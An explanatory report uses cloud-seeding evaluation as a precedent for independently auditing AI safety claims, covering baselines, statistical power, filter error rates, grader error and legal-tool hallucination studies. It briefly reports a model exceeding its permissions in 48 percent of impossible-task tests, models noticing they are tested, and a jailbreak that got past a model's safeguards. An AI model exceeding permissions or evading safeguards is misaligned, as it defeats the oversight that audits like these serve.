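# Independent Review of Vendor Claims: Cloud Seeding as a Precedent for Auditing AI Safety Products

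## What cloud seeders and AI developers claim, and who checks them

Cloud seeding is the practice of releasing fine particles into a cloud so that it drops more rain or snow, or smaller hail. Companies have sold it since the late 1940s, mostly to farmers, water districts, power utilities and governments in dry places. The buyer pays for the difference between the snow that fell and the snow that would have fallen anyway. Nobody can measure the second amount directly, and the company that did the seeding has usually supplied the estimate. *Critical Issues in Weather Modification Research* (2003), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, still found "no convincing scientific proof" that seeding worked.

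AI developers now publish similar figures. They report how often a filter stops a dangerous request or how rarely a model misbehaves, and much of the evidence comes from tests they ran themselves on systems that outsiders cannot fully inspect. This report examines which arrangements brought claims about cloud seeding closer to the evidence, and which of those could do the same for AI.

No published work seems to compare cloud seeding and AI on this point. A RAND report considers other precedents for AI, namely nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* likens corporate AI safety research to the tobacco industry's interference in medicine, though it acknowledges that some leading figures in AI do draw attention to the risks. Salon (2023) mentioned weather control and AI together, but only in a passing remark about small groups that try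 to get around regulators. Cloud seeding is a closer fit than tobacco in one respect, because the main dispute has been over whether the product delivers the benefits its sellers promise.

### How seeding works

A cloud is made of water droplets, ice crystals or both, most of them too small to fall. Without a suitable particle to freeze onto, droplets can stay liquid far below 0°C, and meteorologists call this water supercooled. A winter cloud over a mountain may hold a lot of supercooled water and release little of it.

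The seeder supplies the missing particles, usually silver iodide, which has a crystal structure similar to that of ice. Aircraft, drones or burners on the ground release it as smoke. Ice crystals form where the smoke meets supercooled water at about −5°C or colder. They grow by taking up water vapour and colliding with droplets that freeze onto them, until they are heavy enough to fall. They reach the ground as snow, or as rain if they melt on the way. In warmer clouds, seeders use salt particles instead, to help droplets merge into raindrops.

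The method needs a cloud that already holds the right kind of water. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency, warns in its statement on weather modification, WMO (2025), that nobody can create cloud systems that rain. Even with a good cloud, the smoke may miss it, the cloud may already have plenty of natural ice, or the extra snow may fall outside the area the customer cares about.

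In a 2017 field experiment in Idaho known as SNOWIE, scientists observed the whole sequence in winter clouds over mountains, from seeding to ice crystals forming and falling to the surface, according to *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. How much precipitation seeding adds is much less settled. Estimates of the increase ranged from 0 to 20 percent in the studies that GAO reviewed. Geerts (2022) likewise calls the physical basis robust and the measurement of impact a continuing challenge. A water district pays for an amount of added water, so proof that the mechanism exists does not show whether the district got what it paid for.

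### From a freezer in Schenectady to a tenth of the country

Cloud seeding began at the General Electric Research Laboratory in Schenectady, New York. In July 1946 Vincent Schaefer was making artificial clouds in a freezer there. The day was too warm for the freezer to stay cold enough, so he added a block of dry ice, and the haze turned to snow. That November he scattered a few pounds of dry ice from a rented plane into a real cloud, and a faint trail of snow fell from it. His colleague Bernard Vonnegut found that silver iodide had the same effect.

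General Electric announced the flight the next day. *Weather On Demand*, a history in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, quotes Irving Langmuir, the laboratory's Nobel laureate, as claiming that the method could "generate hundreds of millions of tons of snow over a large area". But the clouds in these early trials held so little water that the amount would have been insignificant even if all of it had reached the ground. According to the National Research Council, this was well known at the time.

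Commercial companies appeared within two years. Burners on the ground made seeding cheap, and customers assumed that at worst it would do nothing. Congressional hearings between 1951 and 1953 found that farmers, ranchers, utilities and towns were paying 2 to 20 cents an acre, or $3 million to $5 million a year in total, for projects covering about 10 percent of the nation's land. That averages roughly 2 cents an acre, so most of the land must have been near the bottom of the price range. The head of the US Weather Bureau complained privately that farmers were "paying for rain that would have occurred naturally".

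Neither he nor the companies could easily have proved who was right. Sponsors were confident that seeding worked and required operators to seed at every opportunity, which left no comparable unseeded storms. Few projects measured what happened inside the clouds. Operators' reports typically compared the seeded period with earlier years, or perhaps with a neighbouring district. Doubt grew, and by about 1956–57 commercial activity had fallen to a quarter of its peak.

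Cloud seeding never stopped, though, and drought has revived it. GAO counted nine US states with active programmes in 2024. Utah, the largest funder among states that pay for seeding directly, approved $12 million in one-time money in 2023 and $5 million a year after that. The Salt Lake Tribune's *As the West dries up, more companies are promising they can make it rain* (2026) describes more sellers entering the market. The company at the centre of Utah's programme is Rainmaker, a drone-based start-up founded in 2023 (Terry, *Meet the company making it rain, literally*, 2026).

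Customers have to judge claims such as the one in Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) that three hours of seeding in Alaska that August yielded 57.6 acre-feet of water, or about 19 million gallons. Rainmaker's own staff traced the seeded patches on radar images and chose how much to subtract for natural rain. To convert radar echoes into amounts of water, they adapted a method from work led by Katja Friedrich, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder and one of the scientists behind SNOWIE. Friedrich sees promise in Rainmaker's drones but is sceptical of the company's published numbers, according to National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West's Water Crisis?* (2026).

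### What counts as an AI safety product

Here, "AI safety product" means anything that an AI developer supplies with a claim that it prevents harm, including safeguards built into a general-purpose model and tools sold separately.

The simplest safeguard is a request filter, which developers call a classifier. This small automated system checks what a user asks, or what the model is about to answer, and blocks whatever looks dangerous. In Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, blocked questions go to a less capable model instead. A monitor follows what a model does throughout a task and raises an alarm, or halts the work, when the actions look harmful. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. That safeguard is part of the model, so nobody can simply switch it off to measure its effect. Other tools offer protection as a service, such as Claude Security, which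 looks for vulnerabilities in customers' software. A vulnerability finder is perhaps the closest AI equivalent to cloud seeding, since it sells a countable output, some of which the customer might have had without it.

The claims vary widely in breadth. At the June launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as "made safe for general use" and said its safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past the safeguards, and the US government put export controls on the model. It lifted them after 19 days. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reported the company's statement that a new classifier stops the Amazon technique "in over 99% of cases". By November, Anthropic was citing strong safeguards as the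 reason it could offer the latest version to all users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The 99 percent figure covers only one technique. The 5 percent figure is how often the safeguards trigger, including false alarms, and does not measure how many dangerous requests get through. Neither figure shows that a model is safe for general use, which is a claim about every technique anyone might try. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, identifies drawing a broad conclusion from a narrow test as a common error.

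Outsiders do some of the checking. An Anthropic executive told the news site Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that Fable 5 had gone through internal evaluations, internal red-teaming (staff attacking their own product) and external adversarial testing. The nonprofit METR tested a later version's ability to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the findings as consistent with the company's own assessment. Government researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried the new classifier and called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Poireault got that quote from Anthropic, so although the testers were independent, the company chose which of their words to pass on.

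### Four roles

Four roles recur in both fields. The operator delivers the product, the sponsor pays for it, the evaluator measures whether it did what the operator claimed, and the reviewer, who took no part in the measuring, judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

| Role | In cloud seeding | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seeding company, or a utility with its own programme | The developer |
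| Sponsor | State, water district, utility, insurer | Business customers and subscribers |
| Evaluator | Often the operator; sometimes a university or a hired statistician | Often the developer; sometimes a nonprofit or government tester |
| Reviewer | National academy panels, government auditors | Few standing bodies; researchers have proposed third-party auditors |

One organisation can fill several roles, and most problems arise when the operator is also the evaluator. WMO advises anyone planning a new project to consult experts who are "as detached as possible from the project".

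The sponsor's row leaves out a difference between the fields. A water district that buys useless seeding loses its own money, so it has some reason to pay for a proper evaluation. When an AI filter fails, much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as the owners of a computer system that an attacker breaks into. The customer may even prefer a weaker filter. Anthropic conceded, in Poireault's account, that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Pressure from buyers is therefore likely to be less effective for AI than it was for seeding. In the Fable 5 case, the pressure came from a government.

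### The vocabulary of a fair test

During a drought in 1950, New York City hired Wallace Howell, a Harvard meteorologist, to seed clouds over the mountains that feed its reservoirs. He seeded 36 times between April and December. Howell compared the precipitation on seeding days with what he expected based on the previous 15 years, and concluded that seeding had added 15 billion gallons of water.

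The *baseline* is what Howell expected without seeding, and the whole result depends on it. If 1950 was going to be wetter than average from spring onwards anyway, this method would attribute the natural increase to his seeding. A *control*, which is a similar area or set of storms left unseeded, guards against that error. Suppose that over many unseeded years the target area received 1.2 times as much snow as a neighbouring area. If the neighbouring area gets 10 inches this winter, the baseline for the target is 12 inches, and a reading of 13.2 inches suggests a gain of 10 percent.

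The seeder can still bias the result by choosing days with promising storms, which would give more rain even without seeding. *Randomisation* removes this choice. Once a storm qualifies under rules fixed in advance, chance determines whether it is seeded. *Blinding* prevents people's hopes from influencing the measurements. In Project Whitetop, a trial in Missouri in the 1960s, the group that did the seeding did not collect or analyse the rainfall data, and the analysts did not know when or where the seeding had happened.

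Chance can still affect the result, because storms differ enormously. A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if seeding did nothing, not the probability that seeding is useless. Many researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, or one in twenty. At that threshold, if twenty companies each tested a worthless treatment, on average one would get a significant result by chance.

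A *confidence interval* is often more useful because it gives the range of effects compatible with the data, usually at the 95 percent level. If a study estimates 10 percent more snow with an interval from −5 to 25 percent, the product could be useless or excellent. Some published ranges measure something else. The 0 to 20 percent in GAO's review is the spread of estimates across studies. Rainmaker gives a range of about 42 to 89 acre-feet for its Alaska flights, but notes that this reflects only the uncertainty in converting radar echoes into amounts of water.

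*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level requires roughly

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

cases in each group, where σ is the typical variation between cases (the standard deviation) and δ is the size of the effect. Take storms whose snowfall varies by half the average, and seeding that adds 10 percent. Then n is 16 × (0.5/0.1)², or 400 seeded storms and 400 unseeded ones. At 20 suitable storms a winter, the trial lasts 40 years. A good control area that halved the unexplained variation would cut it to 10. A two-year trial that finds nothing is thus very weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

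Some of this is far easier in AI. An evaluator can send the same request to a model with the filter on and with it off, and repeat the comparison thousands of times, whereas a seeder can't run the same storm twice. Detecting rare failures still takes many attempts. If a filter blocks 300 attempts out of 300, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts). That bound also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but real attackers look for different ones. An outsider can run the comparison only if the developer provides a version of the model with the filter off.

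## How a cloud seeder arrives at its own figure

Wallace Howell used the rainfall of earlier years as his baseline for New York City in 1950. Evaluators of winter seeding now usually use snowfall on nearby unseeded mountains, a method the trade calls target and control evaluation. It needs only public snow records and simple statistics, so a company can produce an evaluation every summer at little cost.

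Yorty and Cammans (2021) show every step of the calculation in *Target/Control Evaluation of the Central Colorado Mountains River Basin Winter Cloud Seeding*. They wrote it for the Colorado River District on behalf of North American Weather Consultants, a Utah company that has seeded clouds since 1950. The company was hired to evaluate this program and took its maps of the seeding sites from another firm. In northern Utah, it both seeds clouds and evaluates the results.

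### From snow gauges to a percentage

The company first chose its gauges, picking eight automated stations inside the seeded area as its target. For controls, it started with a long list of stations and removed those that earlier seeding might have affected and those with poor records. It tried different combinations of the rest and kept the ones whose precipitation had followed the target's most closely. That left nine stations, scattered from Wyoming to New Mexico.

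Next comes the historical relation between the two areas. The company took 22 winters without seeding, between 1983 and 2009, and fitted the straight line that best predicted the target from the controls:

T = 0.849C − 0.444

Here C is the average precipitation at the control stations from November to March, in inches of water, and T is the predicted average at the target stations. The correlation was 0.907, which means that precipitation at the control stations accounts for about 82 percent of the winter-to-winter variation at the target stations.

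In the winter of 2020–21 the control stations averaged 14.7 inches, so the equation predicts 12.0 inches for the target. The target stations recorded 12.4. Dividing the observed figure by the predicted one gives 1.03, which the company interprets as a possible gain of 3 percent.

The equation was often off by more than that in years without seeding. In 1986 the target got 0.87 times the predicted amount, and in 1996 it got 1.15 times. If someone had seeded in 1996, the same calculation would have shown a 15 percent gain in snow. The equation's typical error is 1.18 inches, about three times the gain for 2020–21. Yorty and Cammans acknowledge that single-season results "carry little statistical significance" and tell readers to look at the average over many winters.

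They also ran the exercise eight times, with four sets of records and two ways of combining the controls. The ratios of observed to predicted were:

| Records | Treatment of controls | Winter 2020–21 | Average of 12 seeded winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation, automated stations | One average | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Precipitation, automated stations | Separate weights | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Snowpack, automated stations | One average | 1.14 | 1.12 |
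| Snowpack, automated stations | Separate weights | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| Snowpack, mixed records | One average | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Snowpack, mixed records | Separate weights | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Snowpack, manual surveys | One average | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Snowpack, manual surveys | Separate weights | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The third and fourth rows use the same target stations, control stations and winter. Seeding appears to have added 14 percent if the evaluator averages the controls, but the target falls 5 percent short of the expected amount if the evaluator weights each control separately.

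Yorty and Cammans set aside the highest and lowest ratios in the last column and summarise the rest as an increase of 2 to 5 percent. This lowers the average from nearly 4 percent with all eight equations to about 3 percent with six. It also removes the one equation that showed no effect, so the published range starts above zero.

That range is the spread between equations, not a confidence interval, but the appendix contains enough data to calculate one. The twelve seeded winters averaged 0.48 inches more than the first equation predicted. Allowing for the scatter between winters and the uncertainty in the fitted line, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.4 inches, or roughly −3 to +10 percent. Seeding may therefore have had no effect or twice the effect the company suggests. Bernard Silverman, a meteorologist who independently evaluated 50 years of seeding on the Kings River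 in California, also emphasised confidence limits over significance tests. Even a more carefully designed study, a randomised trial in Wyoming, could not distinguish a 3 percent gain from zero.

### How chance produces a gain

Suppose an operator's equation predicts 14 inches for the winter and the gauges record 15.4. The ratio is 1.10, so the operator reports a 10 percent gain. Suppose also that in unseeded winters the actual amount scatters around the prediction with a standard deviation of 2.1 inches. The gain of 1.4 inches is then 0.67 standard deviations. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a treatment with no effect would still show a gain at least this large about one winter in four.

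Results of this size are normal in cloud seeding. Osborne and Yorty (2024) note in their *Annual Cloud Seeding Report* on the northern Utah programme that a single winter's gain usually falls within one standard deviation of natural variability.

Suppose the operator now tries five control areas instead of one. If the five comparisons are independent and seeding does nothing, the chance that none of them shows a gain of 10 percent is about 0.75 to the fifth power, or 23 percent, so at least one will show it 77 percent of the time. Real comparisons overlap, because they all use the same target gauges and neighbouring mountains share storms, and this lowers the 77 percent. But the operator can also vary the months, the years and the type of measurement, which raises it.

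This can happen without anyone cheating. An analyst who tries several control areas will find reasons to prefer one, and it is easy to accept a sensible-looking result as a reason. The Colorado evaluation had some protection against this, because the company chose its controls by how well they fitted unseeded winters and has kept the equations it settled on in February 2013. The company concedes that it would have been better to settle them before any seeding began.

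The scatter can also hide a real effect. In *Statistical Techniques and Key Issues for the Evaluation of Operational Weather Modification*, Hsu, Gabriel and Changnon took 35 years of rainfall records from Kansas, repeatedly picked five years at random, and pretended those had been seeded. When they added 10 percent to the rain in those years, the best technique they tried detected the increase in season-long averages only about half the time.

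### Deciding which months count

A dispute in Utah in the 1970s shows how much a cloud seeder's figure can depend on the choice of months. North American Weather Consultants estimated the gain from seeding in the south and centre of the state at 15 percent. The state's water agency commissioned an outside check, and Hill (1977) re-examined the company's data in *Evaluation of Southern and Central Utah Cloud Seeding Program*.

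The company had included November and December 1973 and November 1974, when there was no seeding, and argued that these months diluted the effect. It had left out February 1976 because an exceptional storm had fallen mainly on the control area. Hill separated the seeded months of the first two winters from the unseeded ones. The target received 22 and 24 percent more than predicted in the unseeded months and 6 and 3 percent less in the seeded months, so the whole apparent gain had come from months without seeding. When Hill put February 1976 back, the ratio for the third winter was 0.85.

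Hill also built a baseline from weather-balloon readings, without a control area. It gave ratios of 0.94 and 1.04 for the first two winters, and the report concluded that precipitation was "about what would be found in the absence of seeding". These results are enough to show that the 15 percent depended on which months the company had counted, though two winters are far too few to show that seeding failed.

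Even defensible exclusions can change the estimate. In Colorado, an evaluator might reasonably drop the four winters that had already begun when the company settled its equations. Doing so raises the average gain under the first equation from 0.48 to 0.90 inches. In northern Utah, Osborne and Yorty leave out 2017 and 2023 because of suspended seeding and unusual precipitation patterns. The first reason is sound, since a winter with little seeding provides little evidence of its effect. However, an evaluator can judge precipitation patterns unusual only after seeing how much snow fell and where.

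Splitting up the results has a similar effect. In *Using Historical Data to Evaluate Two Large-Area Operational Seeding Projects*, Hsu and Changnon examined a project in south-western Kansas that neither had run. Over the whole season, rainfall in the target area was slightly below what they expected, by an amount well within chance. They then looked at each half of the target month by month. By one technique, April rain in the eastern half was about 2 centimetres above expectation, a result that chance alone would very rarely produce. But April in the western half was drier than expected, and so was May in the eastern half. A company could have advertised only the April result from the eastern half without saying anything false. One researcher told GAO that some operators may report only their positive results, to justify their programmes to sponsors.

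### A baseline that will not hold still

An operator could avoid much of this by leaving some suitable storms unseeded and comparing them with the rest, but customers have seldom allowed it. Sponsors in the 1950s wanted every opportunity seeded, and Gabriel and Changnon's *Piggyback Weather Experimentation* describes farmers demanding the same about thirty years later, especially during droughts. The storms an operator chose not to seed don't make a fair comparison, because it judged them poor prospects. Evaluators therefore compare whole winters or months, which mix seeded and unseeded storms.

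Gabriel and Changnon suggested a compromise. The operator would seed every suitable cloud but choose at random between two doses or two delivery methods, so the farmers would lose nothing. They estimated that if comparing seeding with no seeding took 8 years, comparing two methods might take 16, because the difference between them would be smaller. If the two methods did equally well, the experiment wouldn't show whether both worked or neither did.

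Comparing seeded years with earlier years can also mislead. Communities often start seeding after several dry years, and if those years stay in the unseeded record, a return to ordinary weather can look like an effect of seeding. Hsu and colleagues recommended dropping the few years just before a programme begins. They had no remedy for the opposite problem, that people may stop and evaluate a programme just when its results look good.

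The method also assumes that the relationship between target and control areas stays the same for decades. If storms start to arrive more often from a direction that favours the target, the ratio rises even if the silver iodide has no effect. Yorty and Cammans expect such patterns to matter less as more winters accumulate. That is reasonable for temporary patterns, but if the shift is lasting, more winters of data would make the estimate more precise without removing the error. One person GAO interviewed warned that climate change could undermine long-term baselines in this way.

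It is hard to say how much damage this does. Hsu and Changnon cite simulations in which, at worst, historical comparisons produced false positives twice as often as the stated significance level implied, and they advised evaluators to halve the threshold. The National Research Council was more critical, noting that scientists usually discount non-randomised comparisons because nobody can rule out such trends. Statisticians had raised similar objections to a government reanalysis of operators' projects in 1957.

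Fewer control areas also remain as seeding spreads. In 2023–24, Utah expanded its programme into areas that contain many of the old control stations. If seeding adds snow at a control station, it raises the prediction and shrinks the apparent gain, so the error works against the operator. Osborne and Yorty stopped updating their yearly comparison and carried the long-term result forward.

### Percentages that flatter

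GAO warns that the percentage increase from seeding depends on how much the storm would have dropped anyway. An extra 0.2 inches is a 200 percent increase if the storm would have dropped 0.1 inches, but only 20 percent if it would have dropped 1 inch. Some of the people GAO spoke to would rather count the added water.

A percentage for seeded storms also does not apply to a whole year. Suppose seeding increases the snow from each seeded storm by 10 percent, and those storms would have brought 40 percent of the winter's snow without seeding. The gain for the winter is 4 percent. A sponsor who planned for 10 percent more water would get less than expected, even though the seeding worked as claimed.

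The northern Utah report contains several percentages that a reader could take as its estimate. The long-term comparisons range from 5 to 13 percent. For the larger, eastern part of the programme, Osborne and Yorty suggest 7 percent, or 6 to be conservative. They give about 8 percent for the programme in their summary and put past estimates at 5 to 15 percent in their introduction. GAO cites Geerts's 2022 review, which observed that press reports, official documents and scientific papers often quote the 5 to 15 percent range but rarely mention the statistical uncertainty.

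Osborne and Yorty then convert snow into river water. Soil, plants and evaporation take some of the melt before it reaches a river, so a given percentage of extra snow produces a larger percentage of extra flow. They calculate that 5 percent more snow would put about 7 percent more water into the Logan River, or over 7,000 acre-feet in an average season. The hydrology is plausible, but the 5 percent is an input to the equation, which can't show whether seeding produced any snow. If seeding added no snow, it added no water to the river either. A sponsor who sees only the acre-feet can't tell that the figure isn't a second piece of evidence.

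### What the operator stands to gain

Operators can make most of these errors in good faith, but they have little reason to look for them. Interviewees told GAO for its December 2024 report that operators who evaluate their own work may have a stake in a positive result, because it can bring a contract extension. Some contracts require no independent evaluation and measure performance only by the operator's activity, such as the number of seeding operations, rather than by the water produced. Under such a contract, a company that seeds every doubtful cloud looks busier than one that waits for a good one. It is unclear how common these contracts are, because GAO interviewed only a few dozen people and organisations and cautioned that their views may not be typical.

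People in the trade had conceded part of this twenty years earlier. The Weather Modification Association, whose members include seeding companies, water managers and scientists, appointed a panel to answer the National Research Council's 2003 report. In *The Weather Modification Association's Response to the National Research Council's Report*, Boe, Bomar and colleagues (2004) disputed much of the Council's report, including its standard of proof. But they saw "much room for improvement" in most evaluations of working programmes, "many of which are presently done in-house", and called for independent review of the techniques to reduce bias. They had built careers in cloud seeding, so this is stronger evidence of a problem than the same complaint from a critic.

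The panel strongly supported randomised experiments for research, but accepted the view that randomisation was not viable for most working programmes. For those programmes it proposed a review of techniques, which may be too narrow. A reviewer who approves a company's method and leaves the company to apply it would probably catch a badly chosen control area, but could easily miss that the company had left a stormy February out of the data.

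## How an AI developer arrives at its own figure, and what outside tests found

Anyone who doubts the Colorado snow figure can redo the calculation, because the snow records are public and Yorty and Cammans printed their equations. Outsiders can rarely do the same with an AI developer's safeguard figures. The developer collects the test requests, runs the model, decides what counts as a failure and publishes a percentage. It often has a good reason to keep the requests private, since a list of attacks that work would help attackers.

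GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a typical example. OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own set of "cyber jailbreak evaluations", compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests ask for help with hacking that OpenAI does not allow, and are worded to get around the model's training. This may be a big improvement, but how big depends on several choices OpenAI made in producing these figures.

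### From test requests to a headline rate

The developer first needs harmful requests. For a related set of Astra tests, OpenAI took difficult requests from real use of its products and from people attacking the model. Hard cases are more informative than easy ones, but the refusal rate on them is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Hard cases can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail on one attack in five, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer tests both on attacks that beat the old model, the old model will refuse almost none and the new one about 80 percent. A run of dry years before seeding starts can make cloud seeding look more effective in the same way. To rule this out, an outsider would need to know where each test request came from and whether the developer chose it because an earlier model had failed on it.

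Training raises a similar problem, because a model that has practised on tasks like those in the test will do better on the test than on unfamiliar tasks. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to clarify which of its alignment tests (tests of whether the model behaves as intended) it had built after training.

The developer then decides how hard the simulated attacker tries. A test may allow one message or a long conversation, and one attempt or hundreds. If every attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because the model always refuses some requests and always answers others. Still, a customer can't work out from a rate per request how long a determined attacker would need.

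Anthropic updated its long-conversation tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new kinds of attack. That is sensible, but a fair comparison with an older model requires running that model on the new tests too.

Results also depend on which parts of the product are switched on. The 91.5 percent comes from a claim about the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and a later search for misuse. If a classifier stopped nine out of ten of the requests Astra let through, fewer than 1 percent would succeed. It might stop far fewer, because wording that fools the model could fool the classifier too. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models did. The safety instructions Anthropic adds on claude.ai improved the results. A business that builds on the model writes its own instructions, so it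 can't assume it will get the better figure.

A large test produces too many answers for people to read, so developers often use another AI model to grade them. The grader's mistakes matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The grader spots 80 of these and wrongly marks 1 percent of the 9,900 harmless answers, or 99, as harmful. The developer would report 179 harmful answers, almost twice the true number. If the grader instead caught only half the harmful answers and raised no false alarms, the developer would report 50. An outsider can measure such errors only by checking a sample of the answers by hand.

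The grader also needs a threshold for failure. A model might refuse to write an attack program but explain the general idea, or it might give instructions that don't work. Whether these answers count as failures depends on how the developer defines harm, and two reasonable definitions can give quite different failure rates for the same answers.

The developer's last step is to choose a headline figure. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and Astra did so 0 percent of the time. Even zero failures in 100 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of about 3 percent. More people probably saw the 0 percent figure than saw the correct warning, later added to the system card, that "the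 absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

### Why most of a good filter's alarms can be false

A refusal rate means little without the rate at which the product blocks harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. Anthropic discusses both rates in its system card for Claude Opus 5. To know what to expect, a customer also needs to know how common harmful requests are.

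Take a filter that catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. The filter catches 95 and misses 5. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags are right. The same filter looks very different on other mixtures:

| Harmful requests | Caught, per million requests | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
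|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |

A developer that tested the filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests could truthfully report that 99.5 percent of the filter's flags were correct, but a customer with the last row's traffic would find that nearly all of the flags it received were wrong.

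The filter may still be worth having. Most classifiers give each request a score and block those above a cut-off, so the developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a lower cut-off raised the catch rate from 95 to 99 percent and the false alarm rate from 0.5 to 2 percent. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, the filter would catch four more harmful requests per million but also block about 15,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one miss could do. Anthropic accepted extra blocking in Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards because it thought misuse there could be catastrophic. The people affected by misses and false alarms may weigh them differently from the developer.

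Some published scores combine the two kinds of error. OpenAI reports "F1 scores" for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content that outsiders can download and run. F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × catch rate × share right / (catch rate + share right)

On ToxicChat, one of two named test sets in the comparison, the larger model had an F1 score of 79.3 percent and the smaller one 79.9. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. Outsiders can rerun such a test, which is an advantage over a private one. But F1 also depends on the mixture of examples in the test set. The filter in the table would score 97 percent on the first row and less than 4 percent on the last.

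When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model was replaced by a weaker one on roughly 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because the testers asked different questions and counted tasks or questions where Anthropic counted sessions. The unit alone can make a large difference. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless requests and a session contains ten, about 5 percent of sessions will have a false alarm.

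Government testers have generally found that getting past safeguards against misuse takes more skill and time than it did a few years ago, but that experts can still do it.

### Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they invent facts, including court cases. Sellers of legal research tools said they had dealt with the problem by having the model look up real documents before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the preprint of a Stanford-led study, quotes their marketing. Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters wrote of avoiding them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

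In the published version of *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the claims with more than 200 legal questions. They wrote the questions by hand and registered them before the test, so they could not drop awkward ones afterwards. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* gives error rates of more than 17 percent for both LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, and more than 34 percent for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives a rate of 43 percent for GPT-4, a general-purpose model without the legal database.

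Two hundred questions are plenty to test a claim of no errors. The 95 percent interval for the error rate runs from roughly 12 to 22 percent for Lexis+ AI and from about 26 to 40 percent for Westlaw, both well above zero. Such a claim is unusually easy to test because one clear error refutes it, whereas disproving a claimed 10 percent gain in snow can take decades.

A seller could object that the study tested something broader than the seller had promised. A tool that links only to real cases might fit the phrase "hallucination-free legal citations" even if it misdescribes some of them. That defence fits LexisNexis's wording better than Casetext's, and it would not help a lawyer who relied on the tool's description of a case. A stronger objection is that the researchers designed questions, including some with false premises, to expose weaknesses, so the rates don't show how often the tools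 fail in ordinary use.

The study did find that the specialised tools made fewer errors than GPT-4, an improvement Stanford HAI called substantial. If the companies had advertised fewer errors rather than none, the same data would have supported their claim.

The results are also dated, since the researchers tested the tools in May 2024 and the journal published the study in 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products seem to have been older versions. The study can't show how accurate the current versions are, but a seller who says the problem is gone could repeat the test.

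### Software flaws found and software flaws fixed

AI tools that find security flaws have had closer outside scrutiny. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for such flaws in important software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, points out that flaws these organisations find and quietly repair in their own products don't appear in any public count. Outsiders can follow only the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read.

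According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2 percent) to be real. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629 to Anthropic's knowledge.

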